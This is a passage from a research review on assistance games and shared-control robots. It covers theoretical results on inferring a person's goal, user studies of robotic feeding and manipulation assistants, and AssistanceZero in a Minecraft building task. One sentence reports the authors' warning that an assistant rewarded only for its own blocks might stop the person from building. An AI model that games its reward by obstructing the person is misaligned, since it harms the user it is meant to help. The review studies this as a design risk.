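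*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a guarantee for a learner that can ask a mentor for help and applies what it learns in one state to similar states. Most learning algorithms with guarantees rely on trying all possible behaviours, which is a bad idea when some mistakes are permanent. This learner's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so regret per step and questions per step both fall towards zero. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the learner would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and only 900 more in the next 990,000.

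### Why the best policy is hard to find

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has only one possible result. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. They are at least as hard as any problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

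The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. One example is the statement that for every $x$ there is a $y$ that makes both "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$" true. The person's hidden goal is one of the two quoted clauses, each with probability one half. The person sets $x$ by flipping a coin, the assistant sets $y$, and the pair scores 1 if the hidden clause is true. The assistant can guarantee a score of 1 by making $y$ the opposite of $x$, since both clauses are then true. If it had to set $y$ before seeing $x$, the best possible average score would be 0.75.

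An assistant can guarantee a score of 1 only if the original statement is true, so a fast method for finding the best policy would also decide such statements quickly. Deciding statements with many alternating variables is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In these puzzles the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, since someone walking towards the kitchen usually reveals something about where they are going. The proof rules out a fast method that works for every assistance problem, but there may still be one for easier kinds of problem.

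### Counting refused offers

One such kind is the *helper-action* model, also by Fern and colleagues. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers help with one action, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If the action suits the person's goal, they take it and the pair earns 1 point. If it doesn't, they do something else that suits their goal. The model assumes that people are competent, always recognise useful help, and lose nothing by ignoring unhelpful offers.

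Regret here is measured against an oracle assistant, which knows the goal, rather than against oracle automation. The oracle assistant earns a point at every step, so any other assistant's regret is the number of its offers that the person refuses.

Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple short-sighted policy does well. It keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far. At each step it offers the action that would suit the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities, and it doesn't plan ahead. Fern and colleagues prove that its expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution:

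$$\text{expected refusals} \;\leq\; \sum_g P(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(g)}$$

The proof shows that each refusal removes at least half of the probability left on the list. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of that probability, the refusal rules them all out. If it suited goals with less than half, so did every other action, including the one the person took instead, and only goals that fit that action stay on the list. A goal with prior probability $P(g)$ can therefore remain on the list after at most $\log_2(1/P(g))$ refusals, and averaging this bound over the goals gives the entropy.

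With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 3 bits, so the person refuses at most three offers, however long the episode lasts. Suppose the goals are folders, and the person reaches each one by making three choices between left and right. Each choice is equally likely to go either way, so any assistant will be wrong half the time and average 1.5 refusals. The bound of three is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible for this layout.

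Other layouts are easier. If the eight goals are rooms along a corridor, the assistant can keep opening the door ahead, and the person will refuse only once, when they turn into their room. Habits also help, because if the person wants one folder half the time and each of the other seven equally often, the entropy falls to 2.4 bits. An assistant that doesn't know about the habit can treat all eight goals as equally likely and still never get more than three refusals.

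The bound becomes much less useful as the number of possible goals grows. Under De Peuter and Kaski's prior, the 20 topic preferences alone have an entropy of 17.6 bits. That gives a bound of 17.6 refusals, which is a weak guarantee for a trip with at most 30 interactions. The task in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, for which the bound would be about 1,300 refusals.

The halving argument also assumes that refusals are conclusive. A person who follows the softmax rule sometimes turns down a good offer by mistake, so no refusal rules out a goal completely. The argument also assumes that the person's goal is fixed and known to them, which excludes people who are still learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) finds that an assistant that ignores this learning can do worse than no assistance.

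### Changing the situation to learn more

Ng and Russell's central difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, partly because the observer sees the person in only one situation. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study an assistant that can change the situation. In their maze task, the person moves a cart around a 7-by-7 grid to collect three rewards, and only the person knows where they are. The assistant can unlock two of the four doors around the cart at a time. It announces its door policy at the start of each episode, and the person plans a route through the resulting maze.

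If the cart always heads for the same corner, the assistant learns that this corner is the most attractive. It has to block that route to learn how the other rewards rank, and it could use gambles to learn how much the rewards differ. Suppose a person equally likes a guaranteed visit to the garden and a door that leads to the castle 60% of the time and the market 40% of the time. On a scale where the market is 0 and the castle is 1, the garden must be worth 0.6 to them.

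Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the assistant can create any transition function and the person always responds optimally, there is a situation in which the person's response fits only the true reward function and rescaled versions of it that lead to the same choices. That situation depends on the reward, so an assistant that doesn't know the reward can't go straight to it, but it can check any guess in a single episode.

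They acknowledge that the power to create any transition function is a very strong assumption, and that unlocking doors gives an assistant far less power. They also give an algorithm for assistants with less power. After each episode, it keeps all the reward functions that fit every response, selects one at random and plays the best policy for it. Its average regret, relative to the best policy it could have announced, falls to zero under three conditions. The person must respond optimally and choose randomly between equally good policies. The assistant must see the person's complete policy, including what they would have done in states they never reached. And any reward function that would lead the pair to perform suboptimally must also wrongly predict at least one of the person's optimal responses.

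In the experiments, this assistant's regret fell well below that of standard IRL within a few episodes. When the simulated person made mistakes and the assistant saw only the routes they took, watching more routes through the same maze helped, but watching routes through new mazes helped much more. Standard IRL was unlikely to do well here because it watched the person in only one randomly generated maze. The experiments therefore support varying the situation more strongly than they support any particular size of advantage.

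### Learning a shared code

All these results treat the person's behaviour as given, except for the teachers in the grid. The 2026 paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how a person and an assistant could develop a code together. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees the current preference and acts, and then the assistant responds. The paper defines *assistance regret* as their regret against the best fixed pair of policies.

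With 20 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ policies for the person and $10^{10}$ for the assistant, which makes $10^{30}$ pairs, too many to search. The paper simplifies the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. If each of the diner's buttons brings a particular dish, the diner only has to press the one that brings the best dish available. Adding a dish to a short menu helps more than adding it to a long one, and these diminishing returns let an algorithm find a good menu in polynomial time. That menu is worth at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best one, or about 63%, which is the source of the paper's target. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

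The two players also have to arrive at the same code without planning it together. In the paper, the person uses an algorithm that rarely changes what an action means, and the assistant uses one that adapts quickly when the meaning changes. Measured against the 63% target, their total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If they agree in advance on how the person will communicate a new policy through a sequence of actions, total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

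These guarantees hold only if the person runs the prescribed algorithm and can work out what every possible action would have earned. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in reaction to what happened earlier. Each round is a single exchange that doesn't change the situation in the next one, whereas a day trip is a long series of decisions under one set of tastes. The paper leaves that case as an open problem.

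### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe games in which the pair can match the oracle. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one before the robot adds the last. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block −1.

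Suppose the robot uses IRL and starts with a 20% belief in the low shape. Someone who wants the low shape always puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape, acting as if alone, does so half the time. A side block therefore only doubles the odds of the low shape, from 1:4 to 1:2 (a 33% belief). The tall shape is still more likely under the robot's belief, so the robot puts its block on top, which completes the wrong shape for a person who wants the low one. If that person had put their own block on top, the low shape would also have been impossible.

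If the robot's initial belief in the low shape is below one third, the person can't prevent this, however consistently they choose. In the paperclips and staples example, the person could make up for IRL's weakness without any change to the robot, but here the robot has to interpret the person differently.

Lazarski and Fisac begin with an IRL robot that sometimes slips, and more often when it is unsure which shape the person wants. After a top block it knows that the shape is tall, but after a side block it is still unsure. A person who wants the tall shape should therefore start with the top block, because the robot will then finish more reliably, while a person who wants the low shape should still start at the side. A robot that expects people to reason like this can infer the low shape from a side block. The person and robot then score 2 points whichever shape the person wants, as they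 would if the robot had known the goal from the start.

A single round of this reasoning provably reaches the oracle's score if the game meets two conditions. Each goal must have at least one signalling action that nobody with another goal would choose, and signalling must not lower the score. The computation is no harder than solving the task when the goal is known.

Few of the tasks so far meet both conditions. In the paperclips example, the person has to give up some reward to signal. The diner has four dishes but only two buttons, and a trip planner who makes one choice among 100 sights can't signal which of a million sets of tastes they have.

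The proof also assumes perfectly consistent choices, and Lazarski and Fisac check the proof by calculating the robot's beliefs about the two shapes, without human participants. Less consistent people are harder to help. Under their formulas, if the slipping robot's consistency is 1 and the person's ($\beta$) is 5, a side block raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 20% to 71%, and the robot builds the low shape the person wants. If $\beta$ is 2, the belief reaches only 42%, and the robot builds the tall shape instead.

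## What happened when real people shared control?

Real people can ignore an assistant, fight it or come to rely on it, but simulated people do so only if a researcher has written that behavior into the human model. Studies with real participants, mostly using games, cursors and robot arms, show both how people respond to an assistant and how much it helps them.

### Doors and recipes

Fern and colleagues tested their assistants on 12 computer science graduate students, who played two games in a single session. In the first, the player fetched a resource, such as wood or gold, from a grid of 49 squares. Doors separated the squares, and the player lost a point for each one they opened. After each of the player's actions, the assistant could open one door, without knowing which resource the player wanted. The player could walk through it or open a different one.

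The version of the assistant that updated its model of the player after every round, and planned with it, cut the player's actions by 55%. A simpler version that kept planning with its original model cut them by 51%. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%. An oracle assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by only 78%, because the player always had to open the first door. The two versions therefore achieved about 71% and 65% of the oracle's reduction.

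The students never played without an assistant, so Fern and colleagues calculated how many actions a perfect player would need alone. Real players would have needed at least as many, so the percentages probably understate the benefit. The saving was still about 50% when students took roundabout routes, and in a survey they said they liked the system's tolerance of such routes. Some students followed the same path whatever the assistant did, while others adapted to the doors it opened.

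In the second game, the player cooked one of eight dishes. The assistant could take several actions in a row, such as opening a shelf, fetching an ingredient or heating the bowl, and the player couldn't ignore them. Fern and colleagues didn't let it pour ingredients, because pouring is irreversible. A cautious version, which waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others, saved 54% of the player's actions. A version that acted sooner saved 64%, even though some of its early guesses were wrong.

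A third test used records of 810 real requests to open or save files, with a simulated user responding to the suggestions. The user needed an average of 1.23 clicks per request when the assistant revised its suggested folders after each click, compared with 1.32 when it made a single prediction. The simulated user took every suggestion that shortened the route to the folder, so the test doesn't measure how often real people would notice or trust a suggestion.

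### Four ways to spear a marshmallow

Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people, aged 19 to 59, for their feeding study, and analysed the results of 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods, which differed in who positioned the robot's fork. Each time, the fork had to end up directly above one of three bites of food, and the robot then speared the bite automatically.

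| Method | What the robot did while positioning the fork |
|---|---|
| Direct control | Followed the joystick |
| Blending | Added its own movement once it was confident which bite the person wanted |
| Continuous assistance | Helped from the start, using hindsight optimisation to weigh all three bites |
| Full autonomy | Chose a bite and moved to it with no input |

Nobody explained the methods to the participants, who knew them only as "method 1", "method 2" and so on.

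Full autonomy was the fastest and needed the least joystick input. Continuous assistance came second on both measures, and 8 of the 22 people never had to change the joystick's mode while using it. Continuous assistance also had the highest average success rate. The difference was statistically significant against direct control and, narrowly, against blending, but not against full autonomy.

Blending was no more successful than direct control and not significantly faster. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came first, when the robot could tell little from the person's steering about which bite they wanted. The robot lacked a confident guess 69% of the time and took 29 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. By then the person had done most of the work. Continuous assistance avoided this problem because all three bites required the fork to turn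 the same way, so the robot could start turning it without knowing which one the person wanted.

Together with the kitchen game, this is good evidence against waiting for certainty, at least when the possible goals share their first steps.

People felt most in control with direct control, followed by blending, continuous assistance and full autonomy. But they ranked continuous assistance significantly above blending, even though it made them feel less in control. They also tended to rank direct control above full autonomy, although the difference wasn't significant and direct control did worse on every objective measure.

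### Why full autonomy was not an oracle

Many participants disliked full autonomy because they couldn't choose their food. One called it the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". An oracle would have chosen the marshmallow, but if this robot chose independently of people's wishes, it would have picked the right bite about one time in three.

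People may therefore have ranked full autonomy low because they disliked giving up control or because they disliked getting the wrong food. Javdani and colleagues could have separated these two causes by adding a condition in which people said which bite they wanted and an autonomous robot fetched it.

Even that robot would sometimes have missed, because its camera located the bites with small errors that people could see and correct. Javdani and colleagues think these corrections explain why continuous assistance succeeded slightly more often than full autonomy. However, their system tended to push the fork back towards the wrong spot, and only some people managed to correct it. A robot that knows the goal but misjudges its location isn't a perfect oracle, so a person who can see the location more accurately can still improve on it.

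### When the robot commits to a guess

Another study by Javdani and colleagues came closer to comparing shared control with learning first and acting afterwards. They had 28 people wrap gifts alongside a robot. Each person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes while the robot stamped the tops, and the two got in each other's way if they worked on the same box.

One version of the robot watched the person until it was 50% confident which box they would choose, then picked a different box and stopped watching until it had finished stamping. Another kept watching and changed its plan if the person changed theirs. A third worked through the boxes in a random order.

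When the robot kept watching instead of committing to a box, people spent less time waiting and less time with their hands dangerously close to its arm. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that has committed to a box can use a better motion planner and move faster. The robot committed to only one box at a time, so a wrong guess did much less damage than it would if an automaton took over the whole job.

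### Feeling in control

In an earlier study by Javdani and colleagues, 10 people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with each of two methods, blending and continuous assistance. Continuous assistance was faster and needed less joystick input. Participants noticed the speed, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant disliked the feeling that continuous assistance had "a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer continuous assistance), the average answer was 2.9, but with so few people this preference wasn't statistically significant.

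The feeding study may have found the opposite preference because its task was more difficult. In the grasping study, people moved the arm with two joysticks and didn't have to change modes, so they had less tedious work to hand over. In the feeding study, giving up some control spared participants the worst part of the task. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also used different robots and different kinds of participants.

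The joystick recordings show that people adapted to the help in different ways. Some who preferred continuous assistance let the robot do most of the moving and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. This is a problem because the assistant interprets each command as if the person were steering without help. Someone who lets the robot do the work also gives it less evidence about what they want.

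A few participants thought they might like the faster system more with practice. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) offers some support for this. Its participants controlled a two-armed robot in three groups, one unassisted and two with different kinds of assistance. In the first task, the average mental workload was 4.3 for the unassisted group and 5.9 and 6.2 for the assisted ones. In the second task, the scores were much closer, at 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0. The assisted groups may have been getting used to the help, but the tasks differed and each group had different people.

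*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Full autonomy took them significantly less effort than manual control, but even with practice, their average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

Collier and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the robot already knew the target, so wrong guesses could not explain the results. Twenty-four people guided an arm towards a single object, and the robot's share of the steering, $\alpha$, took five values from 0 to 1. Higher values improved performance, measured by the length of the arm's path, but reduced people's *sense of agency*, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. Some of the discomfort with assistance therefore remains even when the robot is right about the goal.

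### Learning how much to help

Continuous assistance needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards them. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues did without an explicit model of the goals by using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learned by trial and error to adjust a person's commands. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes tests on the video game Lunar Lander, with a survey of 12 people, and on a real drone, with a survey of 4. Unassisted drone pilots steered at a steady rate throughout the flight, while assisted pilots turned the camera towards the target and then left the system to fly to the landing pad.

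*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a newer system that again uses explicit goals. BRACE uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each target from the direction and strength of the person's input. A neural network then sets $\alpha$ from all these probabilities and the positions of nearby obstacles. Training adjusts the inference and the level of help together, so that the probabilities become useful for assisting as well as accurate.

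Using all the probabilities matters most when different goals call for different amounts of help. Suppose the best $\alpha$ is 0.8 if the person is aiming for a target behind a narrow gap and 0.2 if they want one in the open. The system gives these targets probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best $\alpha$. A system that acts on its best guess sets $\alpha$ to 0.8 and loses $0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.144$ on average. The best compromise is 0.56, which loses only

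$$0.6 \times 0.24^2 + 0.4 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.086$$

Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor past obstacles to a target. Each person completed 72 trials in each of five conditions. In one they set $\alpha$ themselves, in another they used Reddy and colleagues' method, and in a third they used IDA, a 2024 system that steps in only when it rates its own action above the person's.

| Condition | Success rate | Average time | Path efficiency |
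|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
| Person sets the level of help | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
| Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

Farhadi and colleagues report a 36.3% relative improvement in success over unassisted control, a difference of 26.2 percentage points. BRACE also did better than the people who chose their own level of help. They presumably knew where they were going, but they evidently didn't know how much help to take at each moment.

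BRACE had the best ratings overall, though a few people still preferred no help. Its interface may partly explain these ratings. The screen highlighted the target BRACE had inferred and showed how much it was helping, and Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to such features. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people compared several ways of controlling a robot. In each of two tasks, 88% preferred a version with visual or auditory feedback to both direct control and shared control without feedback.

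BRACE gives little help at first, with $\alpha$ averaging 0.28, and raises it to about 0.74 as the goal becomes clear. Farhadi and colleagues argue that the best level of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. In the feeding study, however, early help was the most valuable part of continuous assistance. The tasks may explain the difference, since turning the fork was useful for every bite, whereas moving a cursor towards the wrong target lengthens its path. If so, uncertainty about the goal is a reason to give less help only when the possible goals require different actions.

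### Robots that take spoken instructions

Some recent systems let people say what they want. They use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the grape in the drawer" into movements of a robot arm. These models often interpret the instruction correctly but make mistakes when grasping or releasing objects.

Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, designed a system to address this weakness. The model moves the arm most of the way by itself. When a detector finds that the gripper is close to an object and about to open or close, the system asks the person to take over with a joystick. It then combines the person's commands with the model's predictions. The person can also step in at any other time.

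Seventeen novices used the system to rearrange a table so that it matched a picture the robot didn't have. The task had five parts, including opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup, and each attempt ended after seven minutes.

| Method | Share of the job completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |
| Model alone, following spoken instructions | 13.7% | Ran out of time |

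Assistron was slightly slower and less successful than the joystick alone, but people did less. They used the joystick for 41.7% of the time, or about 135 seconds, and spoke for another 14.8%. They were active for about 183 seconds, around 40% less than with the joystick alone, assuming that steering by hand took their attention throughout.

Participants reported significantly less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick. They also rated Assistron as quicker, though it took 19 seconds longer on average. People may judge speed partly by how busy they are. But participants trusted Assistron less, and they agreed less strongly that the robot did what they wanted.

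Song and colleagues found that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron. Part of this link arises because the saving is the joystick time minus the Assistron time, so anyone whose joystick run was slow by chance also appears to benefit more from help.

The comparison came out differently in *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three simple ways of combining a person's commands with a similar model. Thirteen people controlled a real robot arm while watching it through a webcam. They had 50 seconds per attempt, and in the real-world tasks, knocking over an object ended the attempt.

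| Method | Success rate with the real arm |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 34.5% |
| Equal mix whenever the person steers | 64.3% |
| More control for the model when the two agree on direction | 67.2% |
| Full control for the person whenever they steer | 77.4% |

Under the last method, the person and the model never steered at the same time. It succeeded because people could correct the model when it went wrong and then return control of the arm to it. They steered only 44% of the time. Their average workload fell from 53.8 to 36.2 on a 100-point scale, and nobody ranked working alone first.

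Shared control probably looked better here than in the Assistron study because the task was much harder to do alone. People in the Assistron study could already do 96% of the job with a joystick, so help could save them effort but could hardly improve the result. In this study, unassisted people failed two times out of three, and help more than doubled their success rate. The feeding and grasping studies show a similar pattern in people's preferences.

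Most participants in these experiments were able-bodied, although many of the systems are meant for people with motor impairments. Zhou and colleagues included a case study with a person with quadriplegia, who finished faster with shared control and succeeded at least as often. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose new goals as the task develops. Their 12 participants spent less time steering than with earlier methods.

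### What people reveal, and the comparison that is missing

Experiments with people, unlike simulations, can show whether users change how they steer, how tired they get, whether they would use the system again and whom they blame for failures. In the feeding study, 19 people failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the joystick, the viewing angle or the system. Of the eight who saw full autonomy fail, five criticised the algorithm. Under shared control, participants didn't blame the algorithm for its mistakes. An assistant's reputation may therefore depend on who was steering when something went wrong, which the return doesn't measure.

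Another limitation is that hardly any of these experiments include automation that knows the person's true goal and can carry it out, the condition that makes De Peuter and Kaski's simulations so informative. Fern and colleagues calculated what an all-knowing assistant would save, but no student played with one. The participants who tested BRACE never handed the whole task to a machine that knew their target. The models that worked alone in the Assistron and SAPS studies received the task in words, so they had information about the goal, but they performed too poorly to serve as an upper bound.

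Collier and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception. At $\alpha = 1$, the robot was given the true target and fully controlled the direction of movement, though the arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick. The experiment can show how people feel when a well-informed machine takes over steering. It can't show how much performance an assistant loses by having to infer what they want, because the robot never had to infer a goal in any condition.

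## Do the results hold when the possible goals are too many to list?

An assistant can still save a person work when there are far too many possible goals to list. The best evidence comes from a building game, where the assistant closed roughly a quarter of the gap to an oracle, compared with 97% in De Peuter and Kaski's shop. Nobody seems to have tested such an assistant against an automaton that learns first and then takes over, so we don't know which would do better at this scale.

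In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of cubes. They gave a person the plan of a house and paired them with an assistant that couldn't see the plan. Both could move around, place blocks and break them. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, counting air. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The plans came from houses that people had built for an earlier research project.

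### Why a weighted list fails

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant kept a weighted list of 1,024 hypothetical people. If all $10^{400}$ houses were equally likely, the chance that a list of 1,024 contained the right one would be about 1 in $10^{397}$. A list of a trillion houses would raise the chance only to 1 in $10^{388}$. After the person had placed a few blocks, nearly all the weight would fall on whichever wrong house best matched those blocks, and the assistant would start to build it.

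AssistanceZero, the method that gives the paper its name, uses a neural network that makes a separate guess about each position. For each of the 1,100 positions it gives a probability for each of the ten block types, which makes 11,000 numbers. These can't express every belief. For example, they can't record that the walls are either all brick or all wood. But they are enough to value a single move, because the pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each wrong one. If the network gives wood a probability of $p$ at an empty position, placing wood there is worth, on average,

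$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The move is therefore worthwhile if $p$ is above one half. The network has learned from its practice houses what walls usually look like, so when the person lays the first brick of a wall, the network can raise the probability of brick along the whole wall at once.

### How AssistanceZero plans

The network outputs guesses about the house, a prediction of the person's next action, an estimate of the total future reward, and a policy that rates the assistant's possible moves. A tree search like De Peuter and Kaski's uses the policy to focus on promising moves, the prediction to simulate the person's response, and the guesses about the house to calculate the expected reward of both actions. When a simulation reaches a point that is new to the tree, the search uses the network's estimate for all the reward after that, whereas De Peuter and Kaski's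 search would have counted any reward beyond the next few steps as zero.

The search scores the person's action using the network's predictions after that action, because the action is evidence about the house. The assistant's own move provides no such evidence, so the search uses the earlier predictions to score it.

The network learns by practising with a simulated person. The training program has access to the true house, so it can correct the network's predictions. The network tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised it for moving far from its earlier predictions. In a small test, removing this penalty reduced the assistant's share of the finished house from 25% to 18%. Removing the network's memory of earlier moves reduced the share to about zero.

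After training, the assistant did just as well when it chose moves from the policy alone, without the search. Almost all the computation therefore happens before the assistant starts helping anyone.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that tries out actions and makes the ones followed by higher reward more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house when given the plan. Without the plan, it contributed 0% of the house, and the simulated person needed 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

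At the start of training, nearly every block the assistant places is wrong. A block with a 5% chance of being right loses 0.9 points on average. PPO soon learns to stop building, and then it gets no experience of situations where building would earn points. The reward signal is also noisy because it includes the points the person earns. AssistanceZero is less likely to get stuck because its predictions of the house can improve even in episodes where the assistant builds nothing.

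PPO did a little better when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones. The PPO assistant then built 7% of the house and cut the person's actions to 191. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the person's actions to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, since it might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

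### A better simulated person

An assistant trained with a simulated person may learn to help only people who behave the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight simulated people with recordings of five real players. The table shows how much of the house some of them completed alone.

| Builder | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |
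| Imitation of real players | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Reward maximiser trained with PPO | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser trained with AlphaZero | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

All of these builders could see the plan. The two reward maximisers built much faster than people but predicted people's actions very poorly. The PPO version included some randomness, which makes it roughly a softmax model of a person. The pure imitator predicted actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The best compromise started from what real players tend to do and used search to improve on it.

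Assistants trained with the reward maximisers were the worst at helping the other simulated people. The earlier simulations may have the same problem because they also relied on softmax models, although De Peuter and Kaski's models included habits and the reward maximisers did not.

### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the imitation-plus-search model and tested it on new houses.

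| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero cut the number of actions the person took by 27%. It also raised completion by 2.6 points, but that gain is less certain because it is barely larger than the reported margin of 2.4.

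The first imitation-trained assistant works like autocomplete and acts only when it is confident about what the person will do next. The second had further training on recordings of an experienced player helping others. Both saved only four or five actions, but there were just nine recorded games with a helper, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation as much as needed. The comparison therefore shows that AssistanceZero makes better use of a little human data, but not how good an imitator could become with much more.

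Sixteen real people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the second imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in varying order. None of the helpers could see the plan, and nobody told the participants what kind of helper they had.

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. The expert knew no more about the house than the software did, so AssistanceZero could still improve its inference or its teamwork.

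Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others. An automated system that stopped learning before it started building couldn't have done this.

### How far from an oracle?

The study has no oracle condition, but the two reward maximisers can serve as a rough substitute because they know the goal and build without help. They finished about 80% of the house in three minutes, while real people took ten minutes to build that much. The maximisers also completed the house, whereas the simulated person reached 90.0% alone and 92.6% with AssistanceZero, which therefore closed 26% of the gap between the person alone and the maximisers. AssistanceZero also saved 66 of the 245 actions that full automation would save, or about 27%.

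These figures are very approximate, and the margin of error on the first runs from about 2% to 50%. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the reward maximisers to stand in for people, so better builders may be possible. They don't report the assistant's progress minute by minute, so its speed can't be compared with the reward maximisers'.

The gap is probably larger than in the shop because prior knowledge helps less. In the shop, an automaton that knew nothing about a particular owner could still plan for an average one, and this closed 62% of the gap. No average house would suit everyone. The assistant can dig foundations after seeing an outline, but it can't know where the windows go until the person gives some sign.

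### Helping without inferring the goal

If the goals are too many to list, an assistant could also try to be useful whatever the goal is. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of the person's actions, $S_T$ is the state those actions lead to, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone boxed in by heavy blocks can reach only one square, so their empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If a robot moves a block and they can now reach eight squares, it rises to 3 bits. The robot can increase the person's empowerment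 without knowing which square they want.

Du and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated person trapped by blocks in a small grid, and compared it with a robot that inferred the person's goal from their movements. The table shows how often the person reached their goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
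|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the robot sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so both were stuck. Empowerment avoided this but took longer, because the robot cleared paths the person didn't need. An oracle needed 4.1 steps in the corner.

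Inference may still work with many goals, despite these failures. A robot with a better model of human behavior would have expected people to wait beside a blocked goal, and could have treated the waiting as evidence that they wanted that goal.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, the video game Reddy and colleagues had used. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the software simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the assistant was trained with a bonus for this variation, and 17% when it was trained without the bonus. The assistant mostly steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. Both versions were also rewarded in training for landing at the right site, so the experiment didn't test empowerment alone.

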